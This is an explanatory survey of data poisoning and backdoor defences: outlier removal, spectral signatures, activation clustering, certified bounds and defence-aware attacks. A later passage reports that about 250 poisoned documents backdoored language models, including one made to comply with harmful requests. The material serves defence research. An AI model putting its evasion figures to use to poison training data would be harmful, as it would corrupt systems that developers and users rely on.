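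A centroid rule is harder to fool in this way. The dictionary emails are about 2% of the spam, so they can move the spam centroid only about 2% of the way towards themselves, and they stay far from it. Koh and colleagues similarly distinguish detectors that a handful of examples can strongly affect from those they hardly affect. An attacker who knows the rule can plan for either kind. Cretu and colleagues' endless attack is also a form of masking, but with time slices instead of neighbours.

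### Looking inside a neural network

Backdoored images are hard to detect with any of these rules, because a trigger may be a single altered pixel in an otherwise ordinary picture. Researchers therefore examine how the network represents the picture. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced by a late layer is the network's representation of the input, and its numbers are called activations. If a small mark is enough to determine the label, training tends to make that mark prominent in the representation.

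Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a detector:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the representations $R(x_i)$ of the examples that carry it, and subtract their average $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, again by singular-value decomposition.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
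5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

This reads the decomposition in the opposite way to the rule in the table. There, an example is suspicious if much of it lies outside the main directions. Here, it is suspicious if much of it lies along the top one, because the poisoned examples are supposed to have created that direction. The reason is in the variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label are poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, the covariance of the mixture is

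$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only in the direction of $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off along $v$ separates the two groups, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of either on the wrong side. For 10% poison, the averages have to be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart. For 5% it is 11$\sigma$, and for 1% it is 24$\sigma$. The constant 6 is loose, as they admit, but the trend matters: the rarer the poison, the more it has to stand out.

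They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one run they added 250 marked images with the label "horse", and the network then classified 99.8% of marked test images as horses. The method deleted all 250. After retraining, the figure was 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained without poison. In the worst run they report for this network, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, though the retrained network still misclassified only 2% of marked images. The method could not detect the poison when applied to raw pixels instead of representations. It also deletes many clean images. A defender who doesn't know which label the attacker chose has to remove images from all ten, and if they expect at most 250 poisoned images, this means deleting 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

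*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the score to models of program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection on $v$ without squaring it and flags examples far above the average. This looks like a mistake unless something else fixes the sign of $v$, since the decomposition could just as well return $-v$.

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, tests whether the examples with one label fall into two groups. It records each example's activations in the last hidden layer, separates them by label, and compresses each example's activations to ten numbers. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the examples with each label into two clusters. The idea is that the network classifies a genuine speed limit sign as a speed limit because of the sign's features, but classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit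 because of the sticker, and that this difference shows in the activations.

K-means always returns two clusters, poisoned or not, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to decide:

- Retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new network classify it. Divide the number of examples it assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison. For one class of digits the ratio was 0.01 with poison and 15.18 without.
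- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold gets every case right.

When 10% of the handwritten digits were poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method also worked on film reviews. Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The "negative" class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the smaller cluster's typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun".

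Both methods treat an example as normal if the network represents it like the rest of its class. They therefore miss poisoned examples when the trigger changes that representation too little. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations of poisoned and clean images do not separate well for the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had removed some single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset.

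### Unusual, mislabelled, influential, malicious

These detectors measure different things, and not all of them look for poison. An example can be unusual (far from the others by some score), mislabelled, influential (the model would behave differently without it) or malicious (somebody put it there to do damage). The dictionary emails are unusual, influential and malicious, but their labels are correct. Each property can also occur alone, as four emails in an office's training set show.

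Some outliers are merely unusual. For example, a customer might write in Finnish to an office that otherwise receives only English mail, and the email is labelled "ham". It is far from everything else in the training set, but its words occur in no other message, so training on it hardly affects how the filter treats English mail.

A mislabelled example need not be an outlier. An employee might accidentally mark as spam an issue of a shop's newsletter they subscribe to. The training set contains hundreds of similar newsletters, some wanted and some not, so both labels are common among its neighbours. No outlier score flags it, and one more wrong label among hundreds of examples changes little.

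A training example can be influential without being mislabelled or unusual overall. Suppose a new supplier sends its first invoice, which is correctly labelled "ham" (legitimate email) and reads like all the other invoices apart from the supplier's name. Because no other training example contains that name, this one invoice will lead the spam filter to treat the name as evidence that every later email from the supplier is legitimate.

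In the malicious-only case, the contractor adds a rival's name to an ordinary advertisement for pills, not knowing that the rival has just gone out of business. The email looks like other spam and is correctly labelled as spam. The attack has no effect because no future bid will contain the name.

The centroid and nearest-neighbour rules respond to the first property. The loss rule responds to wrong labels, but also to correct labels on difficult examples. RONI measures only harmful influence. None of them measures malice, which is a fact about the sender, not the email. A defender who deletes outliers to stop an attacker assumes that malicious examples are also unusual. When that assumption is wrong, the defender keeps the poison and deletes the Finnish customer's email.

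### Backdoors as ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that choosing a better outlier score is not enough to solve the problem of detecting backdoors. Methods such as spectral signatures borrow from robust statistics, where a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary picks the rest. The guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the distribution, for instance that it is roughly normal, and nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs.

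Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger even though a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and its label was correct.

Another example involves no tampering with the training data. Pasting a small tennis ball into a picture is enough to make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. By most definitions that is a backdoor, and it comes from how people photograph tennis balls. Likewise, adding antlers to pictures from CIFAR-10 makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

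An attacker could have added the cats in hats, or cat owners could have happened to take the same pictures. The data sets would be identical, so any detector that works from the data alone must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong in one of the two cases. This limit doesn't apply to a defender who has information beyond the pictures, such as the fact that they all came from one newly opened account.

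Every detector relies on some assumption about the clean data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues review those made by existing defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. Certified defences, which guarantee a result against any attack up to a certain size, assume that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. An attack that violates a defence's assumption gets past it. For example, a hat used as the trigger is too large for a defence that assumes a small one.

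Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature $\phi$ is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature, measured as how firmly it favours their given label, when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature were in the training set. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

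$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Pictures of a rare dog breed have a strong feature, because each extra one helps the model a great deal with that breed. Pictures with grass in them have a weak one. Suppose $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, and the defender trains models on random subsets that each contain a share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that, for some margin $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ examples,

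$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ \ge\ \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

There are two reasons to accept this. First, a working backdoor must take the trigger from having no effect on the model's output to controlling it, so $g_{\phi_p}$ must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$. Second, if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the steep rise need not be at $\alpha p$, where the defender measures.

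To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one example based on which other examples were in its training set. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another. An exact search is too slow, so they ran a heuristic search many times, scored each example by how often it appeared in these groups, and deleted the 10% with the highest scores.

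In seven of eight experiments, the estimated strength picked out the poisoned examples almost perfectly. In the eighth, with 5% poison, it did little better than chance. When the model was trained on half the data, additional poisoned examples no longer changed its output, so the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem because additional poisoned examples still changed the output. However, a defender who didn't know which examples were poisoned might not have noticed the problem.

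In an experiment with 1.5% mislabelled poison, an undefended model classified 19.9% of images with the trigger correctly. Activation clustering left this at 19.7% and spectral signatures raised it to only 31.0%, though both methods had succeeded almost completely in their inventors' tests. Deleting the strongest feature raised it to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. On a clean-label attack with 5% poison, however, spectral signatures did slightly better than the strongest-feature method. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, beat the strongest-feature method in six of the eight experiments, but on one clean-label attack it reached only 71.3%, against 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

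A data set that nobody has attacked also has a strongest feature, and this method would delete the examples that carry it. Activation clustering, meanwhile, has trouble detecting backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for triggers in models trained on clean data. When images with those triggers were mixed into clean sets, the silhouette scores overlapped with those of the clean sets alone, and many clean sets scored higher.

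## Removing outliers from poisoned data

The case for deleting outliers starts from what an attacker needs. Poisoned examples that resemble clean ones should hardly change the model, Koh and colleagues reason, so an attacker has to add examples that are somehow different. A defender who discards whatever looks too different should then be safe. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Harmful examples differ from clean ones.
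2. The detector's score reflects the difference.
3. Few clean examples score as high as the poison.
4. The poison that remains does little harm.

All four held when Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on the dictionary emails, but that was a small experiment with a crude attack.

### A bound on the damage

Stated exactly, the claim that harmful examples must differ from clean ones is that no set of examples inside the feasible set $F$ can do much damage. Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to check this for a given data set without trying attacks one at a time. In their setting, the attacker knows the defence and the $n$ clean training examples $D_c$, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples $D_p$, but can't alter the existing ones. The defender deletes everything outside $F$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest. They ask how high the attacker can push the test loss.

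Nobody can compute that directly, so they approximate it in three steps:

- They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training examples. The two are close if the data set is large and the model does not overfit.
- They add the loss on the accepted poison. This can only raise the total, because the loss is never negative.
- They assume that the defender keeps all the clean examples, or at least all the important ones.

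The worst case is then roughly

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Here the attacker chooses poison that the defence accepts, and the defender then chooses the weights that fit everything best. Making the defender choose first can only help the attacker, and it gives an upper bound that is much easier to compute:

$$M \ \le\ \min_{\theta}\left[\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y)\ +\ \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\,\in\, F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\ \right]$$

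Suppose some weights have an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and give no example in $F$ a loss above 2. With 3% poison, the bound is $0.02 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.08$. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.08 means the filter gets at most 8% of the emails wrong. If $F$ were large enough to contain an example with a loss of 20, the same weights would give a bound of 0.62, which is nearly useless.

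Any weights give a valid upper bound, and the defender wants the lowest one. Finding it is practical when the loss is convex, because the search then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The hinge loss is convex in the weights of a linear filter, but the loss of a neural network isn't. The calculation also produces a candidate attack, whose damage is a lower limit on the worst case. If this limit is close to the upper bound, the bound is tight.

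### Results by data set

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The defence combined the sphere and slab rules and used the true centroids of the two classes, which the poison could not move. Nobody could build this fixed defence, but it is informative because a data set that is vulnerable even with it is unlikely to be safe with a realistic one.

The defence worked on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). With up to 30% poison, the certified limit on the error was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attempted attack pushed the error above 4%. The defence failed on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. Just 3% poison, all of it inside the feasible set $F$, raised the error from 12% to 23%. An attacker has a lot of room inside $F$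 because each review has 89,527 word counts, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, and the centroids of the two classes are close together.

When the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, up to 5% poison made little difference, and the certificates for both image datasets still held. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centroids enough to turn the slab, so that the defence accepted examples the fixed version would have deleted. The error then rose from about 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

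The certificate is also limited in practice because computing it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, on data sets known to be clean, rather than as a guarantee for a filter in use.

### Attacks that anticipate the defence

Koh and colleagues (2018, published in *Machine Learning* in 2022) studied attackers who design poison to evade deletion. They separately tested the five rules from the earlier table (centroid distance, slab, nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition). The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender deleted 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against all five rules.

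| Data set | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

Enron is a set of emails from the American energy company. The attacker added 124 poisoned emails, equal to 3% of the dataset. Each defence deleted about 213 emails, more than the attacker had added, but the resulting filter still misclassified one email in four. With 1% poison, the error was already 13%. Older attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against the same five defences, so a defender who had tested only those attacks would have concluded that deletion works.

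The premise that harmful examples are different failed, at least in the form the five rules need. Coordinated poisoned examples can mask one another, as the repeated 62s did in the commuting survey, and they need not have a high loss. The poisoned "emails" did still differ somewhat from real ones. They were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, and a person might have spotted them, so the detectors were partly at fault too. The earlier IMDB result is harder to blame on the detectors, because the defender there had the correct centroids.

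Some of the five rules limited the attacker more than others. Without the centroid rule, an attacker could have changed the filter almost arbitrarily. The slab rule reduced the attack's effect by a few percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour and singular-value rules did not reduce it. The loss rule was much more effective when the attacker guessed wrongly about the defender's loss function or training algorithm. The attackers in these experiments knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Most real attackers know less, so the loss rule may work better against them, though it would be unwise to depend on their ignorance.

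With the centroid rule, a stronger penalty on large weights generally made the poisoning more damaging, even though such a penalty limits the influence of any single example. The penalty restricted the filter so much that it could no longer fit both the poison and the clean emails, and it misclassified some of the clean ones.

Poisoned examples making up 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points to the error. Koh and colleagues note that if training could minimise the number of mistakes directly, 3% poison could add only about 3 points, at least on the training set. The excess comes from the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. Losses with an upper limit might help, but they are harder to minimise and belong to robust training rather than data sanitisation.

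Koh and colleagues doubt that a better detector would solve the problem, because for many ordinary distributions an attacker can still skew the averages even if the defender has a perfect model of the clean data. The commuting survey is a small example. The nine honest answers have a mean of 4.22 kilometres, and three false answers of 6 would raise it to 4.67. Two honest people also answered 6, so no score could distinguish the false answers from theirs.

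### Attacks on one email or one group

The certificate and the tests above concern the average error over all test inputs, but a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid needs only one error. The Enron test set has 1,035 emails, so one more mistake raises the average error by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within any bound that Steinhardt and colleagues could offer. The attacker also needs less poison. Koh and colleagues cite work by Shafahi and colleagues in which about 50 poisoned images were enough to cause an error on a single test image. Because targeted poisoning has to change the model only slightly, the argument that harmful examples must stand out is much weaker here.

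Other attackers might want the model to fail on a group of similar inputs, such as all emails from small suppliers, while it works normally for everybody else. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) named this kind of attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker has a separate sample of similar data but never sees the training set or the model's weights, and can only add training examples, not change inputs after training. Adding 126 examples made a network misclassify 74% of one group of CIFAR-10 pictures, while its accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. In a collection of faces, adding 29 examples raised the error on one group by 50%.

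The added examples follow the distribution of the training data, so few of them are outliers. Jagielski and colleagues tried spectral signatures, activation clustering and several methods that repeatedly delete the worst-fitting examples, and found that all had limitations against these attacks.

They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop a subpopulation attack on a model that makes local decisions, meaning that it judges an input by the training examples near it. Such models include nearest-neighbour classifiers and mixture models, which divide the data into clusters and treat each one separately. For example, a spam filter might give each email the majority label of the five most similar emails in its training set. Suppose the set contains eight genuine invoices from one supplier, and an attacker adds twenty near-copies labelled "spam". Most of the five emails closest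 to the supplier's next invoice will probably be labelled "spam", so the filter will probably give the invoice that label too. The thousands of other emails can't correct this, because they contain no information about how to label that supplier's invoices. A detector that examined the invoices alone would be more likely to delete the eight genuine ones, just as the median rule deleted the honest commuters' answers once false ones outnumbered them.

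The proof doesn't extend to linear filters or neural networks, in which every example affects shared weights, though the experiments show that neural networks are vulnerable in practice. Outlier removal is also poorly suited to this attack because an attacker can outvote small groups most easily, and an outlier rule is most likely to delete those groups' genuine examples.

### Poison with correct labels

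In clean-label poisoning, even a careful reader may find nothing wrong. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had been altered slightly and whose labels were correct. Software may still detect such images, because, as Koh and colleagues point out, they can fool an expert and still be statistical outliers. Koh and colleagues' own poison got past the detectors, though a human reader might have noticed it.

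It is difficult to find a score that reflects the difference. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested different combinations of poisoned images to find the smallest group that was enough to make an attack succeed. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, this group contained only 8% of the 500 poisoned images. In an attack on a pretrained network in which only the last layer was trained, it contained about 90%. These effective images did not have the highest loss or the lowest network confidence, so deleting images by either score removed many clean images and left much of the effective poison.

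The effective poisoned images did differ in their gradients, the directions in which examples push the weights during training. They start from different pictures but must all push the model towards the same wrong answer, so early in training their gradients resemble neither one another's nor those of their class. Yang and colleagues' method, EPIC, repeatedly picks the most central examples of each class by gradient, assigns every other example to the nearest of them, and drops any central example with no others assigned to it.

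Han and colleagues give the defender something extra. In their standard setup somebody has already verified 22 training images, two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection of pictures measures the similarity $\text{sim}(i, j)$ between each remaining image $i$ and each verified image $j$. With $g_j = 1$ for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images, the score is

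$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar images. The defender deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more. Among 50,000 training images with 500 poisoned ones, this found at least 480 of the 500 on average, across three attacks at three strengths, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

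This method deletes examples, but it is hardly outlier removal, because the score measures resemblance to known poison. Somebody must first find two poisoned images, which the 48 annotators found so difficult. The method was also weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoors had worked on about 90% or more of marked images, and the method reduced their success rates to between 13% and 46%. Han and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who knows about it and makes the poisoned images less alike.

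Poisoned examples are no easier to find in text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, in a set of mathematics problems for training a language model. The researchers used three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge to look for the poison. They set the cut-off to flag 2% of the examples, about as many as were poisoned, and most configurations found none. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, a measure that combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. If it flagged 100 examples, it found a little over a third of the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive defences applied to the data, and its tests include a defender who knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets.

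### The cost in clean examples

Further results from Han and colleagues, for a single attack on CIFAR-10, show how much the harm done by deletion varies. The training set has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Deep k-NN deletes images whose label disagrees with those of their neighbours. Meta-Sift ranks the images by how clean they seem, and Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 that ranked as least clean.

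| Defence | Images deleted | Poisoned images among them | Attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC and SAGE stopped the attack equally well, but EPIC deleted 40% of the data to do it. The deleted data contained 60 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas a random 40% would have contained about 200. However, only about 40 of the 500 may matter to the attack, so the 60 that EPIC deleted could have included those.

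The accuracy column needs some caution. Deep k-NN deleted only 186 clean images, which can hardly lower a network's accuracy by almost five points, so most of the drop probably comes from some other difference in training. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found a related problem in a benchmark for backdoor defences, mainly ones that repair a trained model. Training settings had left some of the poisoned models less accurate than they should have been, so certain repairs seemed to improve them. The paper recommends also running each defence on an otherwise identical model without the backdoor and reporting how much accuracy that model loses.

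FLARE, a recent filter that Han and colleagues also tested, caused a clear loss of accuracy. It cut the success rates of all four clean-label backdoors to about 10% or less, but networks trained on the data it kept classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% without a defence.

A filter can also do harm when there is no attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a method for collections of captioned images that adjusts how much it deletes without needing to know how much poison there is. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some competing defences, but the paper lists false alarms on unpoisoned collections as a limitation.

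### When poison is very rare

False alarms matter more as poison becomes rarer. Suppose that 250 documents in a million are poisoned, and that a filter deletes 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It deletes 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one deleted document in 45 is poisoned. For at least half of the deletions to be correct, the filter could delete no more than about 0.02% of the clean documents.

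If outlier removal deletes 1% of a million documents, the 10,000 it deletes will be the strangest in the set, presumably including many in rare languages or on rare subjects. Losing these could harm a language model more than losing 10,000 documents at random, which would hardly affect it.

The 25 documents left behind matter only if they are enough for the attack to work, and their share of the data is a poor guide to whether they are. In image and sound classifiers, a small amount of poison can be enough. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for systems that recognise spoken commands. It removed over 98% of the poison in most cases and never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings, which makes it an excellent filter by the first three premises. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack's success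 rate sharply, and in one test 54 remained after the filter had removed 99% of the poison.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests and planted a backdoor that made it comply. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

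By that standard the filter in the example succeeds, because 25 documents are well short of the 100 that failed. The attacker can respond by adding more:

| Poisoned documents in a million | Left after a filter that catches 90% | Compared with the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | Below the number that failed |
| 1,000 | 100 | The number that failed |
| 2,500 | 250 | The number that worked |

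If an attack needs $T$ documents to get past a filter that catches a share $r$ of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant $T/(1-r)$. A filter that catches 90% forces the attacker to plant ten times as many documents, and one that catches 99% a hundred times as many. This helps, but whether it is enough depends on how easily the attacker can publish text. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently, but poisoned documents often follow one template, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

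The number of clean documents a filter deletes by mistake, by contrast, grows with the data. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's training set would have contained about 155 million documents, and a filter with the same 1% rate of false alarms would have deleted about 1.5 million clean documents to catch 225 poisoned ones.

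The figure of 250 comes from teaching models to produce gibberish, which is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also put their documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker's text first has to survive the collection and cleaning of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces an analysis called HalfLife to measure how much injected text survives this process.

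## Removing outliers from clean data to resist adversarial examples

In 2018, Liu and colleagues removed outliers to protect a model against adversarial examples. The outliers were unpoisoned images that people find hard to classify, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9. Earlier research had found that ambiguous images strongly influence a trained model, and Liu and colleagues suspected that this influence helps attackers. To fit an odd 4, a model has to extend the region it classifies as "4", and the larger region may also include altered 9s. They called this effect "negative generalization".

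### Scoring digits with fonts

The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Single digits cut from the SVHN photographs provided 40,556 images for training and 9,790 for testing.

Canonical sanitisation uses computer fonts as the standard for a normal digit. Liu and colleagues took the fonts on Windows 10, dropped nine that people struggle to read, and kept 340. Drawing ten digits in each font at three sizes and seven angles gave 71,400 images. A network trained on 80% of these correctly classified 98.7% of the remaining font images and 88% of the MNIST training set, although it had not been trained on handwriting. The network gave each handwritten digit's label a confidence between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues deleted every digit whose confidence fell below a threshold.

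The house numbers in SVHN vary too much in colour, angle and lighting for fonts to serve as a standard, so they used self sanitisation, which they also tried on MNIST. They trained a network on the whole training set, then deleted the images for which the network had low confidence in the given label. This method is close to the training-loss rule that Koh and colleagues tested against data poisoning.

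| Method on MNIST | Confidence threshold | Images left | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.7 | 51,241 | 15% |
| Canonical | 0.99 | 44,448 | 26% |
| Canonical | 0.9999 | 30,618 | 49% |
| Self | 0.999 | 56,435 | 6% |
| Self | 0.99999 | 45,769 | 24% |
| Self | 0.9999999 | 24,678 | 59% |

At the strictest settings, the removed examples are hardly outliers in the usual sense. Self sanitisation with a threshold of 0.9999999 deletes more than half of MNIST, including digits that the network classified with 99.9999% confidence.

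### Accuracy under attack

One of their two attacks, the iterative gradient sign method, changes every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the model's loss, and repeats this several times:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta; x_t, y)\big)$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. After five iterations, the network trained on all of MNIST classified only 53.3% of the altered digits correctly. Canonical sanitisation at its strictest raised this to 82.8%, and self sanitisation to 92.6%. Further iterations lowered the accuracy of every model, though strict thresholds still helped. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 95%, compared with 99.3% for the original network, so the error rate may have risen from 0.7% to almost 5%.

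The other attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. It fooled every model, sanitised or not, though it had to make larger changes to fool the sanitised ones. The average distortion, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.1 to 2.55 with canonical sanitisation and to 2.63 with self sanitisation.

The more varied house numbers suffered more from deletion:

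| Threshold on SVHN | Images left | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,556 | 94.26% |
| 0.7 | 39,330 | 93.68% |
| 0.9 | 38,153 | 92.74% |
| 0.999 | 28,420 | 89.41% |
| 0.9999999 | 4,081 | 58.14% |

Elsewhere the same paper gives the accuracy of the unsanitised SVHN model as 98.62%, and it doesn't explain the difference. Deleting the worst 3% of the images lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points from the earlier baseline, but by almost five from this one.

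### A detector built from two models

Liu and colleagues made more of a second use for the sanitised model. They ran each input through both the original and the sanitised model and measured how far the two answers differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the original model gives class $i$ the probability $P(i)$ and the sanitised model gives it $Q(i)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

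The detector's score is zero when the models agree exactly. On MNIST, with a canonically sanitised model, the detector rejected any input that scored above 0.0068, a cut-off that accepted 98% of normal digits.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 7 until the sanitised model gives "7" a probability of 0.20 and "1" a probability of 0.80, while the original model still gives "7" 0.90 and "1" 0.10. The divergence is $0.90\ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.80) = 1.354 - 0.208 = 1.146$, far above the cut-off. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

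| Input | Original model: "7", "1" | Sanitised model: "7", "1" | Divergence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.003 | Accepts |
| Altered 7 that fools one model | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.146 | Rejects |
| Altered 7 that fools both | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.0005 | Accepts |

The detector measures disagreement, so it misses an altered image that misleads both models equally.

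In the MNIST experiments, Liu and colleagues attacked the sanitised model and then combined it with the detector. They counted the system as correct if the detector rejected an altered digit or the model classified it correctly.

| Share of altered digits | After 5 iterations | After 10 iterations | After 15 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the detector | 33.80% | 85.47% | 96.31% |
| Correctly classified among the rest | 99.84% | 72.72% | 1.71% |
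| Correct overall | 99.89% | 96.03% | 96.37% |

The paper labels the middle set of figures as the classifier's accuracy, but the totals are consistent with these figures only if they measure accuracy on the digits that the detector let through. A longer version of the paper gives 94.68% as the last total, which doesn't fit the other figures for 15 iterations.

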